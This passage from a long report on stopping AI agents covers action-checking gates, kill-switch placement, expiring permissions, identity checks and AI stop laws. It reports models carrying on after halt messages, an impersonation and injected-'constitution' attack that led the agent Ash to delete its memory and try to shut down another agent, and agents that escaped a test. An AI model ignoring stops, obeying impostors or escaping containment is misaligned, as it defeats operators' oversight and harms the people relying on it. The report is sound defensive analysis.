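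If the model still carries on, the cause is a tendency to put finishing the task ahead of stopping. Its developer may be able to train this out, but the firm that uses the model can't, and it shouldn't rely on finding a sentence that makes the model stop. The firm needs a stop that takes effect whatever the model does. Munirathinam tested a simple one, a program around the model that looked for the halt message and ended the run. It worked in all 120 trials with six models, which had stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. This result is unsurprising, because the program didn't leave stopping to the models, but it shows how much stopping had depended on their compliance.

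The firm also has to detect when a stop has failed. In 77% of the failures in Biyani and colleagues' tests without preparation, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. An alarm triggered by words of refusal would have missed most of the failures, so any new action after the stop should trigger the alarm.

As a rough comparison, the stop path in the earlier reliability example failed on 0.44% of demands. If stopping also required a model to comply, and the model ignored 3.6% of requests, the path would fail about 4% of the time, or one stop in 25. If the model ignored 47.5% of requests, as Qwen did when they were in plain text, the path would fail almost half the time.

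Asking the model first can still be useful if a timer outside the agent program ends the run regardless, as in the wind-down described earlier. The model's answer then affects only how tidily the work ends.

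## Where the stop command sits in agent software that checks every action

For a stop command to work regardless of what the model does, it has to come from the software around the model. In several designs published in 2026, that software also checks every action before the action takes effect. Developers of such systems must decide whether a stop command goes through the check, jumps ahead of it or takes another route.

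### How a gate handles an ordinary action

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate meant to work with any agent. If the bookkeeper's agent tries to pay a supplier £500, the model produces a request, either as a sentence or as a structured tool call, and the software translates it into a standard form. The form lists who the agent is acting for, the action, the accounts or records it affects, and how far the effects could spread. Requests that mean the same thing should produce identical forms, so the agent can't get a different answer by writing "release" instead of "deploy".

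A policy engine, the program that applies the firm's rules, then evaluates the standard form against those rules and the current state of the system. It returns permit, defer or deny. A deferred payment waits, perhaps for a manager's approval. That approval changes the recorded state but doesn't send the money, and the engine evaluates the payment again. If the engine permits the payment, it issues a permit for that exact payment, and the payment tool rejects any request without one. If the engine crashes, the gate treats the payment as denied.

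On a single workstation, Fatmi measured a median decision time of about 2 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds. A gate that permits a stop at once would therefore add almost nothing to the delay $d$ in the earlier inequality, so the danger comes from stops that the gate denies or defers.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the policy engine more opportunities to intervene. One part of the system decides, and four others carry out the decision: the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data store. The engine can step in at seven points, starting when the agent forms a plan and ending when the software seals its record of the action. It has six kinds of interruption:

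- pause the agent until a condition holds
- escalate the decision to a person or another authority
- narrow the agent's permissions
- modify the proposed action
- defer the action until something else has happened
- roll back to an earlier state and compensate for completed steps.

A plain denial counts as a pause that never ends. Tallam calls the arrangement "stop-anywhere mediation", which could mislead someone looking for a stop button, because the engine itself issues the interruptions in response to steps the agent proposes. A person takes part when the engine escalates a decision. During a long tool call, the engine's next chance to interrupt comes when the tool returns its output.

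Conditions can also change between the engine's decision and the action. *HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each action again immediately before sending it. In the paper's drone example, a model's response contains a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight command and a status message that depends on the flight command. If the map changes, the software withholds the flight command and the status message but keeps the other two. The software runs the final check, uses a one-time authorisation and sends the command in a single protected step. In ten simulated flight sessions, this blocked every outdated route tested. The guarantee covers only the sending of the command, not what the drone does afterwards.

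### A stop as a request or as a fact

How these gates would handle the bookkeeper's "stop" depends on whether the designer classifies it as what Fernandez calls an agent action or an environment action.

If the stop command is an agent action, the gate evaluates it as it would a payment. Fernandez's rules don't let the gate refuse an admissible action, but they do let it escalate one to a supervisor. An admissible stop could therefore wait all night for a supervisor without the gate breaking any of its rules.

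If the stop is an environment action, the gate doesn't evaluate it. The stop changes the system's state, for example by setting a flag that marks the agent as stopped, and the gate applies its rules to whatever the agent tries next. If a rule says that no action is admissible while the flag is set, the gate refuses every later action.

So a gate might block a stop that arrives as a request to evaluate, but it will enforce one that arrives as a fact about the system. This makes the gate a good place to carry out a stop, even if it is a bad place to decide whether to allow one.

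Fernandez doesn't model a stop command, but one example comes close. An administrator takes away an agent's right to edit a file, and this counts as an environment action. The change comes too late, because the gate has already approved an edit and the software carries it out anyway. With a stop in place of the administrator's change, the sequence is

$$s \xrightarrow{\ \text{approve } a\ } s_D \xrightarrow{\ \text{stop}\ } s^{*} \xrightarrow{\ \text{carry out } a\ } s'.$$

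Here $s_D$ is the state in which the approval is on record. Action $a$ was admissible in $s$ but isn't in $s^*$, and it happens after the stop. Fernandez proves that this can occur in any system where outside events can intervene between the decision and the action. Several widely used permission systems work this way, including Amazon's for its cloud services. If the decision and the action form one indivisible step, the gate refuses the action when the stop comes first. Otherwise, the action is already complete when the stop comes.

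Requests that await approval leave a longer gap. Suppose the agent asks to make a payment at noon, the bookkeeper stops the agent at one, and the manager clicks "approve" at five. The payment could go out four hours after the stop. Fernandez shows that the gate has to check the request against the state at the moment of approval, in the same step that carries out the request. Having the stop cancel all pending requests would be simpler.

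Fatmi defines no stop action, no priority channel and no separate route for a stop. The design does include "emergency overrides", which, like human approvals, become part of the state that the engine evaluates. An operator's stop could presumably enter the same way, as another fact for the engine to evaluate. In the test results, the gate denied or deferred in all 200 trials listed under timeouts and a kill switch, but Fatmi doesn't explain what the kill switch was or who could use it.

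To prevent double payments, the software carries out identical requests only once, unless a policy allows repeats. If a designer sent stops through this gate as ordinary actions, five presses of a stop button would count as one request. If that request were waiting for approval, all five presses would wait for the same approval. Next month's stop could even count as a repeat of this month's, unless something in the standard form told them apart.

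In the other two designs, a stop could work by withdrawing the agent's permissions. Under Tallam's scheme, narrowing those permissions to nothing would leave the model running but unable to act through the gate. HALO's final check tests whether an action's authorisation is still valid, so withdrawing the authorisation would block a command that was about to be sent. The designer would have to make that denial final, because HALO treats some blocked actions as recoverable and accepts a replacement with new authorisation, which is useful after a change of map but wrong after a stop.

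Fernandez assumes that the gate can't delay or reorder environment actions. If the bookkeeper's stop command arrives through the agent's message queue, the queue can delay it, so the command isn't an environment action in that sense, even if the designer's diagram labels it one.

### Three places for the stop

Suppose the bookkeeper presses stop while her agent is deleting records and paying suppliers.

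In the simplest design, her command joins the same queue as the agent's requests and goes to the same policy engine. If the engine has crashed, the gate denies the command. If the firm wrote rules about payments and files but none about stopping, the gate also denies it, because it denies by default. If a rule requires the manager's approval and the manager is on a flight, the command waits.

A crashed engine blocks the stop, but it also blocks the agent's next deletion, so the agent can't do much until somebody restarts the engine. However, permits issued before the crash may remain valid until they expire, and tools that don't require a permit keep working. A working engine can do more harm than a crashed one, because it may have a rule that permits the deletions but block the stop because it has no rule for it.

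Another option is a priority channel within the same software, similar to OpenClaw's separate cancellation path for authorised stop commands. The stop skips both the queue and the policy rules, so a missing rule or an absent manager can't block it. Skipping only the queue would save just the waiting time. However, the channel runs in the same program as the agent it is meant to stop, so if that program freezes, the channel does too. A frozen program sends no new requests, but a script it has already launched may keep deleting files.

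Fatmi allows designers to build the gate into the agent's own software, which saves time but assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine. A stop channel in the same place depends on the same assumption. An agent with permission to edit files there might disable the channel, perhaps by accident while updating the software.

The stop can also sit outside the agent's software. A control on another machine revokes the agent's passwords or ends its process, much as a plant's emergency button can reach the valves without going through the logic solver. This control works whether or not the policy engine is running, and whatever its rules contain. Fatmi objects that revoking credentials is "coarse-grained and disruptive". That is a fair criticism if the goal is to refuse one payment, but the bookkeeper wants to disrupt an agent that is deleting her records.

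| Situation | Same queue and engine | Priority channel | Separate mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine has crashed | Denied, along with the agent's new actions | Works if the rest of the program is running | Works |
| No rule covers stops | Denied, while permitted deletions continue | Works | Works |
| Approver is absent | Waits | Works | Works |
| Agent program has frozen | Fails | Fails | Works |
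| Payment has already gone | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A separate stop mechanism has its own weaknesses. Its login may depend on a service that is down, as Cloudflare's customers discovered. If a bank checks the password only at the start of a session, revoking it may not stop payments until the session ends. Ending a process abruptly can also leave work half finished, whereas a priority channel can let the current step complete first.

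These differences are a good reason to have both. The priority channel can carry out the wind-down described earlier, and the separate mechanism can force a stop at the deadline. The bookkeeper should need only one button for both, since she can't be expected to know which part of the software has failed.

None of the designs can recall a payment once it has been sent. Fatmi lets an operator revoke a permit, but this only prevents future use. A stop can limit how many payments go out if the agent sends them one at a time and the software checks the stopped flag before each one. If the agent submits 300 payments as one action, a single approval covers them all, and even a perfect final check can't block the remaining payments once the batch has started.

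### Why "deny when unsure" fails for stops

Both Fatmi and Tallam have the gate deny an action when it can't reach a decision. This is usually right for payments. Suppose the engine can't connect to the database that would show whether an invoice is a duplicate, and nine in ten such payments are valid. If delaying a valid payment costs 1 unit and paying a duplicate costs 200, denying the payment loses 0.9 units on average and permitting it loses 20.

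The emergency button in the earlier example has the same odds, since nine presses in ten are warranted. But a missed stop there loses 1,000 units, and a wrongful one loses 1. Denying an uncertain stop therefore loses 900 units on average, while permitting it loses 0.1. Denying uncertain actions is the worst choice for the button, even though the same rule protects the firm's money in the other case.

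The right default depends on what a wrong decision would cost, so a designer has to set it separately for each kind of command.

Fatmi guarantees that every action eventually gets a decision, but "defer" counts as a decision, so a stop could still wait forever. If a designer keeps a check on stops, the check needs a deadline, after which the stop takes effect without an answer. The deadline should be short enough that the harm done while waiting stays well below the harm a wrongful stop would do.

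Tallam's rule for partial failures also suits payments better than stops. If one system can't do its part of an action, the engine cancels the action and rolls back whatever the other systems have done. Suppose a stop is meant to cut the agent's network connection, revoke its passwords and lock the shared files, but the password system is down. Under that rule, the engine would restore the connection and unlock the files. A stop should leave in place every part that worked and keep retrying the rest.

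### Permissions that run out

A firm can make "deny when unsure" work in favour of stopping by giving the agent permissions that expire after a short time and renewing them while all is well. If the renewals stop, the agent loses its access without anyone having to deliver a stop command. Nitzberg's proposal for chips that need a keep-alive message each minute applies the same idea to hardware.

Tallam requires every permission to expire, mainly to limit how long an attacker could use a stolen one. An agent with a long task needs a controller to renew its permissions at intervals. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions can't last longer than the first's. An action also needs an unexpired permission from every agent in the chain of delegation. If the bookkeeper's firm stops renewing the main agent's permissions, any subordinate agents lose theirs too, even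 if nobody at the firm knows they exist.

The check then applies to continuing rather than stopping. If the policy engine crashes, lacks a rule or is waiting for an absent manager, it doesn't renew the agent's permission to continue, and the agent stops without having to receive a message.

Stopping an agent by letting its permission expire delays each stop and risks unneeded ones. Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds and the controller renews it every 20. When the renewals stop, the agent has between 40 and 60 seconds left, or 50 on average. In that time, an agent that deletes 466 files a second, as in the case TechRadar covered, could delete about 23,000 more. A ten-second permission, renewed every three seconds, would cut that to about 4,000.

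But shorter permissions make the agent depend more on the controller. Suppose the controller has ten outages of 20 seconds and two of ten minutes in a year. The 60-second permission outlasts the short outages, so the agent stops needlessly twice. With the ten-second permission, it stops needlessly twelve times. If the controller serves many agents, they all stop at once each time.

Combining expiry with an ordinary stop command avoids most of this trade-off. The command revokes the permission immediately, and the expiry matters only if the command fails to arrive. The firm can then choose a longer permission, perhaps a few minutes, and accept greater losses if the command fails.

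The scheme also has to be hard to defeat. If a script renews the permission every 20 seconds regardless of what the agent is doing, the permission will expire only when the script breaks. Before each renewal, the controller should check for problems, such as whether the stopped flag is set or whether the agent has deleted more files than its task requires. The agent shouldn't be able to renew its own permission or change the clock that determines when it expires. The bank or file store also has to check the expiry time at every action, because otherwise the agent could keep using an expired permission.

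Expiring permissions don't suit some tasks. A permission that runs out halfway through a payment may cause the same confusion as an abrupt stop, unless the controller grants enough time to finish each step. If an agent keeps a machine stable, its permissions should not expire unless a safe fallback is in place.

### What a stop leaves running

A gate can stop only the actions that pass through it. Fatmi states that the design's guarantee fails if any tool can bypass the gate. Some of the agent's work may also run outside the firm's own software, in a model on an AI company's servers and in scheduled jobs on a cloud provider's servers.

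*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible interventions by level, from the hardware and physical infrastructure that run an AI system to the software and communications that let it act. The owner of each level has the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, but may not be the system's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

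For the bookkeeper's agent, the levels might look like this:

| What stops | Who can stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The AI company | Tool calls in progress and scheduled jobs |
| The agent program | The firm | Subordinate agents on other machines |
| Access to the payment account | The bank | File deletions |
| The network connection | The firm or its internet provider | Deletion of files on the same machine |
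| Power to the server | The hosting company | Copies and jobs on other servers |

The model chooses the agent's actions, but cutting it off may not stop the actions it has already requested. If the agent program is working through a list of 5,000 deletions, for example, it can finish them without the model. In this case, the firm would do best to stop the agent program first, then revoke its passwords and cancel its scheduled jobs.

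A broader intervention shuts down more but does more collateral damage. Cutting power to a shared server might stop the firm's website and payroll along with the agent. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. They note that blocking a user's network address or access might be enough to stop malicious use of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader shutdowns, coordinated among different owners.

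That coordination is part of the stop path too. If the bank takes 20 minutes to answer the telephone, a stop that depends on the bank takes at least 20 minutes, however fast the policy engine is. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person giving the order needs to know, including where the incident originates, who controls the right mechanism, how to reach them and how to verify that the intervention worked. The firm can find out most of this before the agent's first run. It can list every place where the agent can act or leave a job running, along with each owner's emergency contact, and update the list whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

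## Who may order a stop, and how the order is verified

When the bookkeeper telephones the bank to freeze her agent's access to the payment account, the bank will ask who she is, because otherwise anyone with the firm's name could freeze its payments. Verifying identity is the check most worth keeping for a stop command, because it doesn't depend on the state of the accounts or on the agent's view of its own work. But it takes time, and it can block the person who has seen the danger.

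### A stranger with the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on AI agents that talk to people through Discord, a messaging service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a user called Chris. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. Ash refused because the account's permanent Discord user ID didn't match Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation there, so it relied on the name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner.

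On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. It also changed its name and reassigned administrative access. It is less clear whether Ash shut down. The case summary says it complied with a shutdown, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing one. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the attack is possible but may not usually work.

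Shutting down would have done the least damage, because Chris could have restarted Ash and lost only the work it would have done in the meantime. The deleted memory can't be recovered without a backup. The false identity also let others use Ash as if they owned it. In a later test, another researcher used that identity to make Ash send a defamatory accusation to its full mailing list.

Ash made one decision about identity and applied it to every request. A safer control would accept modest proof of identity for a halt and require strong proof for deleting files, changing the owner or restarting the agent. The stop control should only be able to stop the agent, so that an impostor who got through could halt it but not take it over.

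For most office agents, a forged stop therefore does little harm. An agent that watches for break-ins needs a stronger check, because a thief would want to switch it off. So does the clinic's night telephone agent, unless its calls automatically go to the nurse when it stops.

In another test, a researcher with a real grievance but no authority over the agent, Ash, talked it into withdrawing without forging anything. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and this researcher, one of the six, demanded larger and larger amends until it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered whenever somebody new addressed it. After more than an hour, its owner, Chris, sent one message telling it to stay, and it did.

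A genuine sender can also pass on somebody else's command. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a written "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added a "Security Test Day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash emailed an agent called Flux to try to make it shut down. The email really came from Ash, so it would have passed a check of the sender's identity alone. Flux also needed to check whether Ash had any right to stop it.

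### Buttons that anyone may press

Anyone can use an escalator stop button or a train alarm without proving they have authority, and the law deals with misuse afterwards. Perez reports that London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Without a count of genuine alarms, the malicious share of all activations is unknown. But a 19-minute delay is a small drawback if the same handle also brings help to a passenger in danger.

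Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Perez points out that when everyone present can press a button, it may be impossible to tell who pressed it. On a train, there may at least be cameras and witnesses to help identify the person.

People also have to know that they are allowed to press the stop button. After a man died in the Boston escalator accident described earlier, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop button within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but the campaign cost far less than redesigning the escalator.

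In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account. An identity check would shut out the one person able to act. The child could use an ordinary switch on the oven without logging in, and the switch would carry little risk of abuse because only people in the kitchen can reach it.

A stop control on the internet has no such protection, and a local fine wouldn't deter a stranger in another country from misusing it. A networked agent therefore needs at least some check on who sends the command.

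### Trained staff who decide

In chemical plants, where a mishandled shutdown can cause a release, American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse work that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't stop the plant. California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. According to Perez, refineries in the state must let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and must give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

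This lets one person recommend a stop and another decide whether to order it. A cleaner can report a strange smell without knowing which valve to close first, and an operator who agrees that a stop is needed can order it without finding a manager. But if the operator is busy or disagrees, the recommendation doesn't lead to a stop.

Training doesn't guarantee the right decision either. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, received alarms about high pressure. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Four workers died. Letting more people order a shutdown would have helped only if one of them had understood the alarms.

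The bookkeeper's firm could copy the Californian arrangement by letting any employee flag the agent and authorising two or three people to stop it. If only one person were authorised, a needed stop might have to wait while that person was on holiday. The firm could also have a flag stop the agent automatically if no authorised person answers within a minute. That would suit an invoice agent, which can halt safely, but not a reactor.

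### A supervisor who has to see the machine

The European Union's machinery regulation sets a stricter condition for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. Point 3.2.4 of its safety requirements allows a remote supervisor to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position only while the supervisor can see the areas where it moves and works, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are functioning.

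The condition makes sense for starting and moving, since a person could be standing in front of the wheels, but it could block a needed stop. Suppose dust covers a tractor's camera and a farmhand phones the supervisor to say that the tractor is heading for a ditch. The supervisor has good evidence of danger but can't see the field, so the remote stop won't work if the software enforces the condition literally. A failed protective device would also disable the remote stop, even though such a failure is one of the best reasons to stop.

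The regulation reduces this risk by also forbidding the machine to operate when the supervisory function isn't active. If the whole link fails, the tractor should halt without a command. The farmhand may also be able to reach an emergency stop on the machine itself. The remaining danger is a partial failure, where the link is still up, so the tractor keeps going, but the picture is too poor for the software to accept a command.

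The condition that a supervisor must have a view is better read as restricting starting and moving, with loss of the view treated as a reason to stop. Requiring a view even before a stop has some merit, because a supervisor who can't see might halt the tractor across a railway line, or halt the wrong tractor. But a designer can handle the railway line by marking places where the machine must not come to rest, as the Underground's alarm does with tunnels.

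If a software agent's activity log freezes, its supervisor no longer knows what the agent is doing. It would be a mistake for the control panel to disable the stop button until the log reloads.

### Proving who sent the command

Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID, which would have let it recognize the person impersonating Chris in any channel. They note that this works only on platforms with stable IDs, and that any system relying on how people present themselves remains open to the same attack. Cryptographic proof of identity, or several independent forms of proof, would be safer.

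To make a digital signature, the bookkeeper's phone uses a secret key stored on it to sign a short message that names the agent, the command and the time. The stop control checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create one. A stranger who copies her name still can't sign a message, and altering a signed message makes the signature invalid. Because the message includes the time, the stop control can reject a recording of today's stop that somebody sends again next month.

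Each part of this check can also block a genuine stop. The bookkeeper may have left her phone at home, so the firm could keep a physical button in the office that needs no key. Her phone's clock may also be wrong, so that the control rejects her message as too old. A generous time limit makes this less likely and adds little risk, since a repeated stop usually does much less harm than a rejected one.

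The program that carries out the stop should check the signature itself, rather than leave the check to the model. The Ash case shows what can happen when a model judges identity from a conversation. A model that has gone wrong might also reject its real owner.

The control can also stop the agent first and verify the sender afterwards. Suppose verification takes a minute, a runaway agent does 10 units of harm per second, and a needless one-minute pause does 1 unit. Checking first allows 600 units of harm for every genuine stop, while stopping first causes 1 unit for every false one. Stopping first is therefore better unless false stops outnumber genuine ones by more than 600 to 1. For an agent that guards against break-ins, a false pause might do 3,000 units of harm, and checking first would be better if there were more than one false stop for every five genuine ones.

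A stranger could exploit this arrangement by sending repeated false stops. If these came as often as passengers misused Greater Anglia's alarms in 2018, and each halted the agent for ten minutes, the agent would lose about 36 hours a year. A determined attacker could keep it off permanently. The firm could then have the agent ask unknown senders for proof before it stops, while still obeying known senders at once.

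If nobody confirms or cancels the stop, it is better for an invoice agent to stay off until an authorised person lifts it. If the agent resumed by itself after ten minutes, a night cleaner's warning would lapse before anyone had read it.

### What the law provides for AI

So far the order has come from someone close to the system, but a government may also want to stop an AI system whose owner won't. The owner may well hesitate, since Vermeer of RAND told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a company that shuts down its system loses money and falls behind competitors.

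Older safety laws differ in how much checking they require before an official can act. Perez notes that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The inspector can only tell the employer and workers about the danger and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court first isn't practicable.

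Laws on AI vary just as much. The table draws on Perez's survey and the text of the American bill, which is not yet law.

| Law | Who may order or carry out a stop | On what ground | How fast, and with what review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stop button | People assigned to oversee the system | Left to their judgement | At once; no public authority can use the button |
| EU AI Act, market regulators | National authority | A system breaks the rules and presents a risk | The company gets at most 15 working days to act |
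| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The company must comply unless it has good cause |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of safety duties | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies "when necessary" | Serious incident | Companies must act themselves and notify the authority |
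| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | The order applies during review; first decision within five days of a petition |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a stop that leads to a safe state, but only for high-risk systems, which probably wouldn't include an agent that just pays invoices. The requirement isn't in force yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is mainly for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

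Even then, the Act will require makers to build a stop button without settling what evidence justifies pressing it. A separate clause requires a business that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if the business has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. The threshold is rightly low, but the decision is left to the business that benefits from the system. Many systems are built on large general-purpose models. The European Commission can require the provider of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

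Korea's older law comes closest to a public emergency stop. The head of any central agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, without a dedicated institution behind it, would work in a real emergency. Spreading the power means that one absent official can't block a stop, but a company would have to recognise a genuine order from any of dozens of agencies, most of which it has never dealt with.

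Two other features weaken the Korean provision. The science minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one it never built. A company may also refuse for good cause, which lets it judge the order it receives, and if it thinks its system is working properly, it may sincerely believe it has good cause. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order an operator to end a violation, but only after an investigation, so it would be little use against an agent that does its damage in seconds.

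### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let one official order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The sponsor's draft of 13 July would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all or selected users, and shut the system down.

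The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
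- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, described as a loss of control.

The Secretary could act before anyone dies, because a system hiding something from a monitor is enough. But the draft sets no standard of proof, so "determines" could mean anything from a strong suspicion to a completed investigation. All four categories also exclude events during structured testing. In July 2026, according to Perez, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the systems of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that this fell outside the definition because it happened during testing. A clearer clause would end the exemption once a system leaves the test environment.

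A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

In this sequence the argument comes after the stop, which seems right for a system that can halt safely. But stopping first could do harm if, say, a hospital depended on the model. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the order to be proportionate. It also has the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a possible switch to a backup system when writing the rules. A company that receives an order would also have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government would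 then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

The draft gives the company no equivalent way to verify that the order is real. Faced with a penalty of $20 million a day for disobedience, the company's staff might well obey a convincing forgery. The department and each company could fix this at little cost by exchanging signing keys and emergency telephone numbers beforehand and practising with them.

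Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026. In August, Lieu had called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it and Senate bill 5417 among the proposals, and noted that some of the proposals would let officials order a stop. They also cite an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. Its announced purpose was to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch, which suggests that it prepares for a stop power more than it grants one immediately.

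### How rarely anything stops

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Only the European law, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

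Seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that cover much the same ground, and counting them as one would reduce the total to 28. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which don't have legal force. Even so, Perez found no instrument that provides for halting an agent in several places at once, which may be necessary when it runs on several companies' servers.

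For the incident study mentioned at the beginning, Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database to see what happened in practice. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded every case without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules set before that stage, and personally decided the cases involving agents or physical harm. Excluding the 187 cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

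In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classed 340 as cases in which somebody could have used an available stop and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but missing, because there was no legal or institutional authority for it in 506 cases and no technology in 126. In the cases involving agents, technology was missing more often (30 cases) than authority (5). A new law on who may order a stop would therefore have made little difference in most of those agent cases unless it also required somebody to build the technology.

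These numbers are uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 63% by chance, because most cases had the same answer. The chance figure follows from Perez's adjusted measure of agreement, which was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on feasibility was lower, at 60%. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which both models had agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, and found that 5 of the answers needed changing.

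Perez classed deepfakes and similar fabricated content as lacking a legal remedy, which accounts for much of the legal majority. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. The database also leaves out most stops that prevented harm, so 80% isn't a general failure rate. The coding didn't record whether an identity check had delayed a stop. Still, the 340 unused stops suggest that having the means to stop a system often isn't enough.

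### An order obeyed first and disputed afterwards

In June 2026 the American government used export controls, which were designed for another purpose, to force two AI models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Perez recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

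Anthropic disputed whether the order was justified, but nobody disputed that it was genuine. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

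Anthropic obeyed the government's order while disputing it. It trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages until Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. If the government was wrong, users lost about nineteen days of service unnecessarily, but if it was right, keeping the models running during an equally long dispute would have let anyone who knew the method use it.

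That is a good case for obeying first, but the order worked badly in two ways. The government never published the directive or its legal basis, so outsiders couldn't assess it. The order was also aimed at only some users, but Anthropic had no narrower control and had to cut off all of them. A company that can suspend a single group of users, as the Kill Switch Act would require, can obey such an order without cutting off everyone else.

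### Reviewing the stop and lifting it

Obeying a stop order first is fair only if somebody reviews it soon afterwards, because a stop can do lasting damage even when a court later rejects it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the American government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another to the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

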